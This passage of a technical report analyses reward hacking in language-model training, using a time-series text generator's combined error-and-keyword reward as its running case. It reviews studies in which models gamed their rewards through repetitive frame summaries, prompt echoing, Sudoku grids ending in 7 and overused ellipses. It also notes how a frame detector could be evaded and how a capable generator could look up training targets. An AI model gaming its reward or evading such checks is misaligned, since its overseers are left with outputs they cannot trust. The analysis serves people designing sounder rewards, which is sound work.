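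#### What the subtraction does

Without a summary, the second model filled 33% of the blanks correctly. For example, if "Chile" is still visible in the article, "Santiago" is a good guess for a blank near the word "capital". The subtraction in step 4 removes this share, so a summary gets credit only for what it adds.

Subtracting the same number from the reward of every summary of an article makes the score easier to interpret, but it can't have changed what the summariser learned. The summariser writes two summaries of each article, one by always choosing the most probable next word and the other by sampling. Training raises the probability of the sampled summary if its reward is higher than the other's, and lowers it if its reward is lower. The strength of the update depends on the difference between the two rewards, which the subtraction leaves unchanged.

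The same is true of DPO, which uses only the order of the two texts, and of GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. Discouraging an exploit in any of these methods requires a correction that differs between candidates for the same input.

#### The exploits and the penalties

During training, the summariser repeated itself and often hit the word limit mid-sentence. In one case, it wrote only summaries of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filled in with names and keywords from the article. These consistently earned a small positive coverage score, but they were often wrong because the people named hadn't necessarily talked to each other.

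Laban and colleagues responded with three penalties. Each takes 2 points off the reward when a program detects the pattern.

| Pattern | How the program detects it | Share of summaries with the pattern after training |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Any sequence of three words occurs twice in the summary | 2% |
| Unfinished sentence | The summary lacks the marker that the model produces when it has finished | 5% |
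| Filling in a frame | Over the last 100 summaries, some word appears at the same position more than half of the time | 2.5% |

In "X talks with Y about the Z", the third check catches "talks" as the second word and "about" as the fifth. A deduction of 2 points is severe because, at a weight of 5, it equals 0.4 of coverage, slightly more than the human-written summaries score for coverage.

The frame check is the most interesting of the three because it compares many texts. A single summary saying that two people talked about a subject may be good, so the exploit is visible only as a pattern over many articles. But the check depends on the exact position of each word. If X is sometimes "Obama" and sometimes "the Chilean president", "talks" moves from second place to fourth. A summariser could also keep every word below the 50% limit by rotating among three frames. Laban and colleagues don't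 report either evasion.

The check would need some adjustment for a generator like TeR-TSF's, because accurate descriptions of time series tend to start alike ("The series shows ...") and the check would penalise them too. The 26-word sentence in the earlier table would pass the other two checks, because it is complete and repeats no three-word sequence.

#### What the finished summariser got wrong

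The finished system's summaries scored higher on its reward than human-written ones. On a standard set of news articles, the system's summaries averaged 0.404 for coverage and 0.627 for fluency, which gives a reward of 2.65. The human-written summaries averaged 0.392 and 0.612, which gives 2.57, and they were longer. Laban and colleagues point out that the system's higher reward is unsurprising, since it was trained on these two scores.

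The first author then checked by hand 200 of its summaries and 200 from each of two systems trained on human-written summaries, without knowing which system had produced each one.

| System | Summaries that contradict the article | Summaries with an ungrammatical sentence | Average length of copied passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary Loop | 24% | 18% | 7.8 words |
| Bottom-Up | 31% | 15% | 14.8 words |
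| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 11% | 7% | 25.2 words |

In one of the inaccurate cases, the article reported that religious weddings had become less popular in Britain, but the summary said couples were "opting for religious ceremonies". A sentence like this can help fill a blank where "religious" was removed, even though it reverses the finding.

We can't attribute all 24% to the keyword reward, since Bottom-Up had no such reward and contradicted the article more often. The most accurate system also copied the longest passages, and copying whole sentences leaves fewer chances for error. Still, the hand check found a false statement in about one summary in four, even though the system scored high on keywords and fluency and its reward penalised the known exploits.

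Laban and colleagues kept the two scoring models fixed throughout because training them alongside the summariser "could enable the models to coordinate and cheat", the private-code problem described in the previous section. They present this as a precaution and didn't test what would happen otherwise. In TeR-TSF, only r1 carries this risk, because its forecaster keeps training. The program that counts keywords for r2 never changes, so the generator can exploit it but can't form a code with it.

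### Sentences built from required words

The CommonGen dataset is a simpler test of keyword coverage. A model receives a few everyday concepts and has to write a sentence that uses all of them. For "kid", "room" and "dance", a good answer would be "The kid loves to dance in her own room."

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, used it to compare ways of training T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. As rewards, they used six scores that compare a sentence with human-written ones, mostly by shared words, rather than coverage itself. When they applied these rewards to T5 directly, it learned to repeat the words in the prompt. They still found reward hacking after subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the output shared word sequences with the prompt. When they first trained T5 on human-written sentences, the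 problem didn't appear, and they left the penalty out.

The table shows the results for METEOR, one of the six rewards, with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. SPICE is a separate measure that compares the objects and relations in a sentence with those in the human-written sentences.

| Training | Concepts covered | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 0.115 |
| Reward only, with the penalty | 79.7% | 0.161 |
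| Human-written sentences only | 94.5% | 0.299 |
| Human-written sentences, then reward | 97.7% | 0.295 |

The untrained model covered nearly as many concepts as the one trained on human-written sentences (first and third rows), but its SPICE score was less than half as high. A designer who looked only at coverage would think the two models performed similarly.

In the last row, reward training after a good start raised coverage by another three points, improved METEOR slightly and left SPICE about the same. Although the automatic scores rose overall, human raters did not prefer the sentences from models with the extra reward training.

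The starting point probably matters so much because it determines which exploits the model can easily find. An untrained T5 already tends to echo its prompt, so the reward had many echoes to reinforce. TeR-TSF is in a better position because Qwen3 writes fluent English from the start. The prompt that Su and colleagues describe also omits the keyword list, so the model has no list to echo. Its likely shortcuts are those a fluent model already has, such as stock phrases about trends and cycles.

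Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Text Generation with Global Guidance*, used coverage as the reward on the same dataset. Their score is the share of required concepts that appear in the sentence, which is r2 with each word counted once. The model had already learned from human-written sentences, and the reward training was a single pass through the data at a very low learning rate. Coverage rose from 88.7% to 91.5%. Perplexity also rose, from 79.7 to 94.7, so the sentences became less natural by that measure. The generated sentences' overlap with human-written ones barely changed.

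When Lu and colleagues added a fluency score based on perplexity to the reward, coverage still reached 90.5% and perplexity stayed at 81.2. The added score therefore preserved most of the gain in coverage while preventing most of the rise in perplexity. This is encouraging for keeping a keyword score in the reward, at least when training is this light.

One of their examples also shows that a fluency score can favour a correct sentence over a wrong one. Given "throw", "ball", "pitcher" and "batter", the model without reward training wrote "A batter throws a ball to the pitcher." The sentence uses all four keywords but reverses the roles, since in baseball the pitcher throws to the batter. Their full system got the roles right, and the language model behind the fluency score gave its sentence a much lower perplexity, 11.9 against 38.5.

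A language model can detect this mistake because its training text covers many baseball games. But it can't determine from general text whether gasoline prices peaked last winter. "Prices fell after the winter peak" reads equally naturally whether or not there was a peak, so a fluency score would do little to prevent the false claims that r2 encourages.

### Keyword checks in training models to follow instructions

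Developers of general-purpose language models now use similar checks on a larger scale. They take ordinary requests and add requirements that a program can verify, such as including a certain word, writing at least three paragraphs or avoiding commas. They reward the model when its response meets these requirements, but the check doesn't measure the response's quality.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares three OLMo 3 models after preference training with DPO to their counterparts after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In all three pairs, the model trained with verifiable rewards met more of the requirements but gave worse responses. This is consistent with reward hacking, as the paper notes. Word requirements were only one of many types, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from them. But the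 models are recent and wrote well to begin with, so it is harder to attribute the CommonGen results to the weakness of small, old models.

Such training can also produce a narrow skill. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of requirements that models are unlikely to have been trained on, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones. Similarly, a generator rewarded for covering a keyword list might learn to use the 20 listed words freely without getting any better at describing a series in other terms. The paper also acknowledges that requirements a program can check may seem unnatural or contrived, and that a program can't check many of the things users ask for.

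Rewarding a count can also go wrong when the things counted are not words. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model explore more by rewarding the number of distinct states it reached while reasoning. The number rose sharply at first, and then the accuracy of the model's answers dropped significantly. The training used GRPO without the usual KL penalty.

Evaluators can miss such a decline if they don't measure it. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and several developers judge instruction following on IFBench only by the share of requirements met. A model that met more requirements would move up in their rankings even if its responses got worse.

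## What happens when the two scores are added

Under the full reward, r = w1 · r1 + w2 · r2, a text can make up for a worse forecast by containing more listed words. How often this happens depends on the weights and on the training method, which can cancel much of the weights' intended effect.

### How much error one keyword offsets

One more keyword raises r2 by 1/|K|, which adds w2/|K| to the reward. A rise of Δ in the mean squared error subtracts w1 · Δ. The two cancel when

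Δ = w2 / (w1 · |K|)

How much squared error one keyword offsets depends on the weights and the length of the keyword list. The examples below use equal weights of 1 and the invented list of 20 keywords from the previous section, because the real weights and list are unpublished. With these values, each keyword offsets 0.05 of squared error.

Suppose text A contains 3 keywords and leads to a forecast with an MSE of 0.230, while text B contains 5 keywords and leads to an MSE of 0.260. Text A's reward is −0.230 + 0.15 = −0.080, and text B's is −0.260 + 0.25 = −0.010, so text B gets the higher reward even though its error is 13% larger. A text with all 20 keywords and an MSE of 0.631, the finished system's average, scores 0.369, which is more than the 0 scored by a text with no keywords and a perfect forecast.

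Whether 0.05 is large depends on the series. Su and colleagues' r1 training reduced test error compared with text from the untrained generator, and the table converts that reduction into keywords. The last column compares 0.05 with the error of a forecast from past values alone.

| Domain | Drop in MSE from r1 training | Keywords worth the same | One keyword as a share of the error without text |
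|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 1.500 | 30 | 3% |
| Health | 0.300 | 6 | 3% |
| Agriculture | 0.189 | 3.8 | 11% |
| Energy | 0.070 | 1.4 | 20% |
| Economy | 0.027 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Environment | 0.025 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Traffic | 0.001 | 0.02 | 42% |
| Social Good | 0.000 | 0 | 4% |

In Traffic, one keyword adds fifty times as much to the total score as the whole gain from r1 training. In Climate, that gain adds more than covering every keyword on the list. The same weights can therefore make the keyword score dominant in one domain and minor in another. Rescaling every series to a standard deviation of 1 doesn't prevent this, because some series are much easier to predict than others.

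These drops are averages over a test set, but training compares two texts for the same stretch of data. Their prediction errors may differ by much more or much less than these averages, and Su and colleagues don't report that difference. Anyone building a system like this should log it before choosing w2.

If r1 were divided by the error of a forecast made from past values alone, a keyword would offset the same percentage of error in every series. A forecasting system can also work without a vocabulary score. *TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward to how much a language model's output improves the forecast. The language model passes numbers to the forecaster instead of prose, so it has no keywords to include.

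The exchange rate describes which trade-offs the sum permits. TeR-TSF's results give no sign that the generator sacrificed prediction accuracy for keywords overall, since test error fell when the keyword score was added to the reward. The generator could still have made the text less truthful to include more keywords.

### Why the error term hardly restrains stuffing

In TeR-TSF, r1 probably does little to deter keyword stuffing. Irrelevant words could spoil the forecast, but adding one word to a 200-word text moves the averaged vector only 1/201 of the way towards that word's vector. The added keyword lowers the total reward only if this small movement raises the MSE by more than 0.05. If the forecast errors average zero over the period, moving the whole forecast up or down by s raises the MSE by s², so the one added word would have to move the forecast by more than 0.22 standard deviations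 of the series (the square root of 0.05). If the forecast is already too high or too low, a smaller movement in the wrong direction is enough, but a movement in the other direction lowers the error. A keyword unrelated to the outcome is about equally likely to move the forecast in either direction.

Retraining the forecaster can weaken the deterrent further. Once nearly all winning texts contain the same keywords, those words add nearly the same amount to every average, and the forecaster can learn to correct for it. Including the keywords then barely raises the prediction error.

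All this follows from the published equations, and nobody has measured it. The forecaster may also learn to react strongly to certain words, such as "rise" and "decline", so using them in the wrong place would increase prediction error. The keywords that add the least error when stuffed into the text are therefore likely to be neutral ones, such as "pattern", "range" and "average".

### What DPO keeps of the sum

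Because DPO learns only which text won, it trains the generator towards text B as a whole, including whatever wording made the forecast worse.

The weights still matter because they determine how often a difference in keywords outweighs a difference in error. Suppose w1 is 1, one of two candidates has one more keyword than the other, and the difference between their errors is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The text with more keywords then wins with probability Φ(0.05 · w2 / s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A probability of 50% means that keywords have no influence.

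| Typical difference in error (s) | Text with more keywords wins, w2 = 1 | Text with more keywords wins, w2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 54% |
| 0.005 | Almost 100% | 84% |

A tenfold cut in w2 nearly removes the influence of keywords in the second row but not in the third. The third row is the main concern if the forecaster hardly reacts to text, as Nguyen and colleagues found for two other Time-MMD forecasters. The candidates' errors are then almost equal, so the keyword count determines the winner in most pairs even at a low weight.

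DPO trains on pairs of texts, so a builder could discard every pair in which the text with more keywords has the larger error. Training on the remaining pairs would never teach the generator to accept a worse forecast in exchange for more keywords. It would still reward keywords when the errors are nearly equal. No one has tested this filter on TeR-TSF.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

With two texts per group, GRPO uses no more of the reward than DPO does, although it is often described as using more. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation of two rewards leaves only the sign of their difference.

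With more texts, the division can cancel the weight on the keyword score. Suppose four texts lead to the same forecast error and contain 3, 3, 3 and 4 keywords. The last text's reward is 0.75 · w2/20 above the group's mean, and the standard deviation is 0.433 · w2/20. In the division, w2/20 cancels, leaving an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. That is the largest advantage any text in a group of four can get, and it stays the same however small w2 is. (With the sample standard deviation, which some programs use, the figure is 1.5.)

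Exact ties are rare, but near ties have almost the same effect. With errors of 0.230, 0.231, 0.229 and 0.230, the last text's advantage is still 1.73, and cutting w2 to 0.1 lowers it only to 1.65. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001 and exactly tied errors, cutting w2 to 0.01 still leaves about 70% of the advantage.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this cancellation when training language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The models earned 10 points for finishing a task and a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, all attempts received the same main reward, and the bonus made up much of the remaining variation. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and all three runs collapsed,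 with the models predicting their observations almost perfectly but finishing at most 1% of tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the bonus.

Enlargement alone doesn't explain the collapse, because runs without the bonus had a similarly small penalty for invalid actions and didn't collapse. Wang argues that a bonus is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while dominating the advantages. A keyword score fits this description until all the texts in a group reach the same count, which may never happen if repeated keywords add to the score.

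*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses scores that move in equal steps, as the keyword score does. It shows that scaling within groups can enlarge a single step by a factor equal to the number of steps in the scale. With a list of 20 keywords, a text that contains one, in a group where the others contain none, gets the same advantage as if it contained all 20. In one of the paper's experiments, on recommendations, training with such a score diverged. Training worked with an added control on length and a different model, so the paper treats the enlargement as a worst case.

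#### Leaving out the division

Without the division, the last text in the example gets an advantage of 0.0375 · w2, so a smaller weight again has a smaller effect. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) leaves out the division, and in its test rewards rose faster and peaked higher. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that responses were better and more varied without the division when the rewards were noisy and close together.

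Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *GDPO*. They trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, the model's calls improved but it never learned the format, and 0% of its test outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% with the division. A builder who leaves out the division therefore has to check that the generator still learns from both scores.

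### When one score varies more than the other

Each score's influence on GRPO depends on how much it varies within a group, as well as on its weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for large groups and uncorrelated scores, the correlation between a score and the advantage equals the score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Suppose that within a group, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the keyword counts have a standard deviation of 2 words, which is 0.1 in the reward. The advantage then has a correlation of about 0.98 with the keyword score and only 0.2 with the prediction-error reward, although both weights are 1.

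Ichihara and colleagues also measured the effect in translation from English to Japanese. They added a readability score, which favours easy Japanese words, to BLEURT, a learned score for translation quality. Readability varied more than BLEURT. When they trained a Llama model with GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. When asked to translate a sentence about technology, the trained model wrote simple English with no Japanese in it, which scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons.

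This is probably the closest measured case to adding a keyword score to a prediction-error reward, since one of the two scores depends mainly on word choice. The damage wasn't universal, though. With two other models, BLEURT also fell, but the judge still preferred the trained versions in 53% and 66% of comparisons.

#### Scaling each score separately

Their remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each score by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them. With the Llama model, it raised BLEURT to 0.66 and the judge's preference to 69%. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, does the same and then applies the weights:

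A = w1 · A1 + w2 · A2

A1 and A2 are the advantages that GRPO would compute from each score alone. The method adds them, then rescales the sums over the whole training batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method as a setting called "normalize_then_sum" in the training library TRL.

In the group with tied errors and 3, 3, 3 and 4 keywords, A1 is 0 for every text and A2 is 1.73 for the last text. At w2 = 0.1, the last text's combined advantage is 0.17 before the final step. That step rescales all groups together, so a low keyword weight still keeps this advantage small relative to those in groups where the errors differ.

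When the group contains only texts A and B, each scaled score is +1 for the better text and −1 for the worse one. At equal weights, A's lower error and B's higher keyword count cancel, and the generator learns nothing from the pair. If w1 is larger than w2, A scores higher overall. It would do so even if its error were only 0.0001 lower, because GDPO enlarges small differences within each score. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each score's weight by that score's spread in the group. If the forecaster barely reacted to text, GDPO would turn random differences in error into full-sized advantages.

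The evidence that GDPO beats GRPO with two scores is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 81% with GDPO and 76% with GRPO. Olaleye and colleagues compared the methods on a similar task with the same model. Average training reward was 0.985 with GDPO and 0.986 with GRPO, and accuracy on new prompts was 0.474 with GDPO and 0.479 with GRPO.

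Some newer methods also correct for correlation between the scores, which can end up penalising one of them. Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction called whitening on mathematics problems, with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the required format. The format score counted only when the answer was correct, so the two scores were almost perfectly correlated. Whitening gave the format score a negative weight, and the score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. For two scores with weights a and b, whitening makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 here. If texts with more keywords also tended to produce better forecasts, the same correction could train a generator to avoid keywords.

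#### The easier score rises first

Scaling the scores doesn't change how hard each one is to raise. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and another for keeping to the limit. With both GRPO and GDPO, a small model reached a nearly perfect length score in about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped at first. In a larger model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

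The keyword score, r2, is probably the easier part of TeR-TSF's reward to raise. The generator only has to write more of the listed words, whereas to raise r1 it has to change a forecast it doesn't control. A modest cut in w2 may therefore have little effect.

### Caps, thresholds and products

A designer can also replace the plain sum. The table applies five rules to texts A and B and to two more texts. Text C is stuffed with 12 keywords and has an MSE of 0.400. Text D has no keywords and an MSE of 0.225.

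| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.080 | −0.010 | 0.200 | −0.225 | C |
| Cap: no credit beyond 3 keywords | −0.080 | −0.110 | −0.250 | −0.225 | A |
| Error threshold: keywords earn credit only if the MSE is at most 0.24 | −0.080 | −0.260 | −0.400 | −0.225 | A |
| Keyword minimum: at least 3 keywords, then error alone | −0.230 | −0.260 | −0.400 | Rejected | A |
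| Product: exp(−MSE) · r2 | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.402 | 0 | C |

A cap limits the total error that keywords can offset, here to 0.15. Below the cap, keywords still offset error at the same rate, so a text with three keywords and an MSE of 0.36 would score higher than text D. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a softer version for GDPO that changes each score's weight according to how close the score is to its maximum.

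The error threshold prevents keywords from compensating for a bad forecast, but it doesn't limit keyword stuffing once the forecast meets the threshold. A text with an MSE of 0.24 and all 20 keywords would score 0.76. A fixed threshold would also be too strict for Climate and too lax for Traffic. A more sensible threshold would be the error of a forecast from past values alone, computed for each stretch of data.

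Liu and colleagues tested this kind of rule by giving the length reward only to correct answers. On difficult competition problems, the model's accuracy was 55.4% before training, 53.1% after GDPO training with the ordinary length reward and 57.7% with the conditional one. The share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the length weight also had more predictable effects when the reward was conditional.

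If the reward requires a minimum number of keywords instead of adding a keyword score, a text that meets the minimum can't make up for higher prediction error by including more keywords. With a minimum of three, for example, the generator could still add the same three keywords to every text, but it would get no extra reward for including a fourth.

The product is the worst of these alternatives. Multiplying r1 by r2 directly would penalise extra keywords, because r1 is negative. The version in the table therefore turns the error into a positive number first. A text without keywords then scores zero, but raising the count from 3 to 4 offsets ln(4/3) = 0.29 of squared error, almost six times as much as in the sum. Even the twentieth keyword offsets slightly more than 0.05.

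### Holding each score at a set point

A constraint applies to the average over many texts, whereas caps and thresholds apply to each text separately. The training program adjusts the weight to meet the constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual form, with one main objective and minimum levels for the others. For keyword stuffing, a fixed target is more useful than a minimum because it also limits how high the score can go.

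In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used such targets to train GPT-2, now a very old model, to continue conversations. They rewarded high scores on METEOR, which compares the wording with a reference reply, and on a measure of whether the output matched that reply's intent, such as asking or informing. They averaged several other automatic measures of text quality as a stand-in for human judgement.

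1. They trained on each score alone and recorded where the quality measure stopped rising and began to fall.
2. They fitted a surface to these runs to find the best combination of the two scores, which differed from the two separate turning points.
3. They made staying close to the original model the main objective, and set the two values from step 2 as targets.
4. During training, the program raised a score's weight when the score was below its target and lowered it when the score was above. The weight could become negative.

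The resulting model did better on the quality measure than one trained on a weighted sum with tuned weights. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did targets taken from each score's separate turning point. When Moskovitz and colleagues instead maximised the weighted sum and used the targets only as ceilings, training was less stable and the results were worse.

In a system like TeR-TSF, the rule for the keyword weight could be

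w2 ← w2 + η · (0.2 − average r2)

where η is a small step size and 0.2 corresponds to four keywords out of 20. If the texts averaged more than four keywords for long enough, w2 would become negative and further keywords would lower the reward. But half of the texts could contain eight keywords and the other half none, and the average would still be on target.

Choosing the target is the difficult part. Moskovitz and colleagues needed repeated access to their quality measure, and a builder of TeR-TSF would need readers to rate texts with different numbers of keywords. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method with a single learned reward, repeated the search several times and chose the most cautious target. TeR-TSF's schedule is another obstacle, because with four rounds of DPO the program could adjust w2 between rounds only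 three times, so the initial weight would already have to be nearly right.

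## Why more optimisation widens the gap between score and goal

The weights in the reward determine which of two texts scores higher. When the worse text scores higher, the damage also depends on optimisation pressure, which is how far selection and training move the generator towards high-reward text. More candidates per input, more rounds and larger updates all increase this pressure. A flaw in the reward may hardly matter when the generator writes one draft, but it can dominate the output after the generator is trained on the highest-scoring of many drafts.

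*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can occur at once, and each can affect either part of TeR-TSF's reward.

### Regressional: selecting for luck

In the simplest model, the proxy score equals the text's true quality plus random error. Picking the text with the highest score therefore selects partly for quality and partly for error that happens to raise the score.

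The prediction-error reward, r1, depends partly on luck, because chance events over the next 12 weeks can bring one forecast closer to the truth than another even when the two texts are equally informative. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their measured errors differ only by normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best of 2 then looks 0.011 better than the average candidate and the best of 10 looks 0.031 better, but these advantages disappear on new data.

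Usually the texts do differ somewhat in quality. If quality and luck are both normally distributed, the real share of the apparent gain is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(luck))

as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive. With standard deviations of 0.01 for quality and 0.02 for luck, the share is 20%. The best of 10 looks 0.034 better and is really 0.007 better.

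The keyword score, r2, doesn't vary by chance in this way, because the same text always gets the same count. But the count varies between drafts for reasons unrelated to quality, such as whether a draft uses "a peak" or "peaked". Of ten drafts, the one with the most keywords leads partly because of such accidents of wording.

If the error in the score is normally distributed, selecting more strongly for high scores never lowers the expected quality of the text, but quality improves less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues use this to argue that a fall in true quality must come from a different kind of error or some other cause. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, the score and true quality become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring texts.

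r1 cannot exceed 0, which limits how lucky a text can look. r2 has no upper limit if repeated keywords count. Language models sometimes get stuck in a loop, and a draft that repeats "trend" 100 times scores 5 with a list of 20 keywords. If one draft in 1,000 does this, a group of ten contains such a draft 1% of the time and a group of a thousand 63% of the time. When it is there, it will nearly always win.

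### Extremal: leaving the range where the score worked

A proxy may track the goal well over the usual range of cases and fail beyond it. In ordinary market reports, a higher keyword score may well go with a fuller description of the series. But a text with 18 of the 20 invented keywords has to mention a rise, a decline, a spike and a plateau. Few series contain all of them, so the text becomes vague or false. A designer who checked the keyword score only on reports with up to five keywords would not have found this problem.

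r1 can fail in the same way. Among ordinary drafts, a mention of a real refinery strike may help both the forecaster and the reader. A harder search for low error can reach odd mixtures of words that shift the averaged vector usefully and tell a reader nothing, like the gibberish prompts that Deng and colleagues found.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear case of reward gaming in news summarisation. The reward was a classifier's judgement of whether a summary was faithful to the articles. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries had at most two tokens, while the shortest in the classifier's training data had seven. Summaries this short can hardly contradict an article, but they are useless.

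*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than selection for luck because behaviour changes sharply. Small-scale tests can show no problem until the change occurs.

### Causal: producing the sign without the thing

An analyst who has studied the yearly pattern in a series is likely to write "seasonality", so in human reports the word may be a sign of careful analysis. Training a generator to insert the word raises r2 but doesn't produce the analysis.

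A text's r1 score depends on how the forecaster uses it, so TeR-TSF changes how texts are scored whenever it retrains the forecaster on the highest-scoring texts. The prediction error can then fall because the forecaster has learned to use patterns in the text that mean nothing to a reader, even if the text has become no more informative.

Pang and colleagues measured how strongly training can amplify a feature that merely accompanies high scores. One experiment used Sudoku, in which a model has to complete a grid of numbers:

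1. They trained a classifier on a million completed grids, half labelled valid and half invalid.
2. They planted 500 wrong labels, 0.05% of the total. These grids were invalid but had the label "valid", and they were the only grids in the data that ended in 7.
3. The classifier judged 99.3% of test grids correctly. But when they gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them.
4. They trained a generator with the classifier's estimate of validity as the reward.

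Soon about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training. A generator trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

In a second experiment, the flaw in the reward was unintentional. The reward for Chinese-to-English translation came from a model trained on experts' markings of errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error, presumably because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. After training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reward training. Another run overused the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the annotated data, and produced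 sentences in which countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". All these translation runs used a KL penalty.

The reward model in the Sudoku experiment was accurate by any ordinary standard, but optimisation still exploited its rare mistakes. r2 is easier to exploit because it credits "seasonality" in every context by design, so the generator doesn't have to find a rare mistake.

### Adversarial: people or systems with other aims

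A measure can also fail because someone responds to it. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward.

To take two invented examples involving people, a team whose bonus depended on r1 could drop the weeks that are hardest to forecast, and a supplier paid by r2 could put the same keyword-filled sentence into every report. Gao and colleagues describe adversarial failure in a trained model as the model actively manipulating the proxy, and they considered their own models too weak to do this. Nothing suggests that TeR-TSF's small generator does it either. A much more capable generator with web access could do it by looking up the "future" values used in training, which are historical records.

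### What the unhackability theorem rules out

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, which makes it safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically.

Ranking every policy identically is a stricter condition than it sounds, because a proxy can rank every text correctly and still be hackable. Suppose only three texts are possible:

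| Text | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

A generator that always writes B averages 0.6 for quality and 0.3 for the proxy. One that writes A half of the time and C the other half averages 0.5 for both. The second generator therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though its average quality is lower. To rule this out, the proxy would have to match the spacing between the texts' quality scores as well as their order. The same reversal can happen without randomness, since a generator that wrote C for half of the series and A for the rest would have the same averages as the second generator.

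Restricting the generator to a list of approved texts therefore doesn't make a proxy unhackable. Even three texts allow infinitely many generators, one for each way of assigning them probabilities. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The same argument applies to all generators within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. This limit may reduce the damage, but it can't remove every pair of generators that the proxy ranks wrongly.

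By contrast, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that r1, r2 or their sum is such a proxy. A builder with five saved versions of a generator could have people rate texts from each, then check whether the ratings and the reward disagree on any of the ten pairs. A result of no disagreement would apply only to those five versions.

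With a hackable proxy, how soon training reaches a badly ranked pair, and how much harm this does, are empirical questions.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues provided the standard measurements. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so they let a large model stand in for the human judges:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined true quality.
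2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these labels and served as proxies.
4. The researchers optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n selection (writing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score) or by reinforcement learning.
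5. They tracked both scores as the output moved away from the starting model.

They measured that movement as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in the gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising past the peak.

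For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone:

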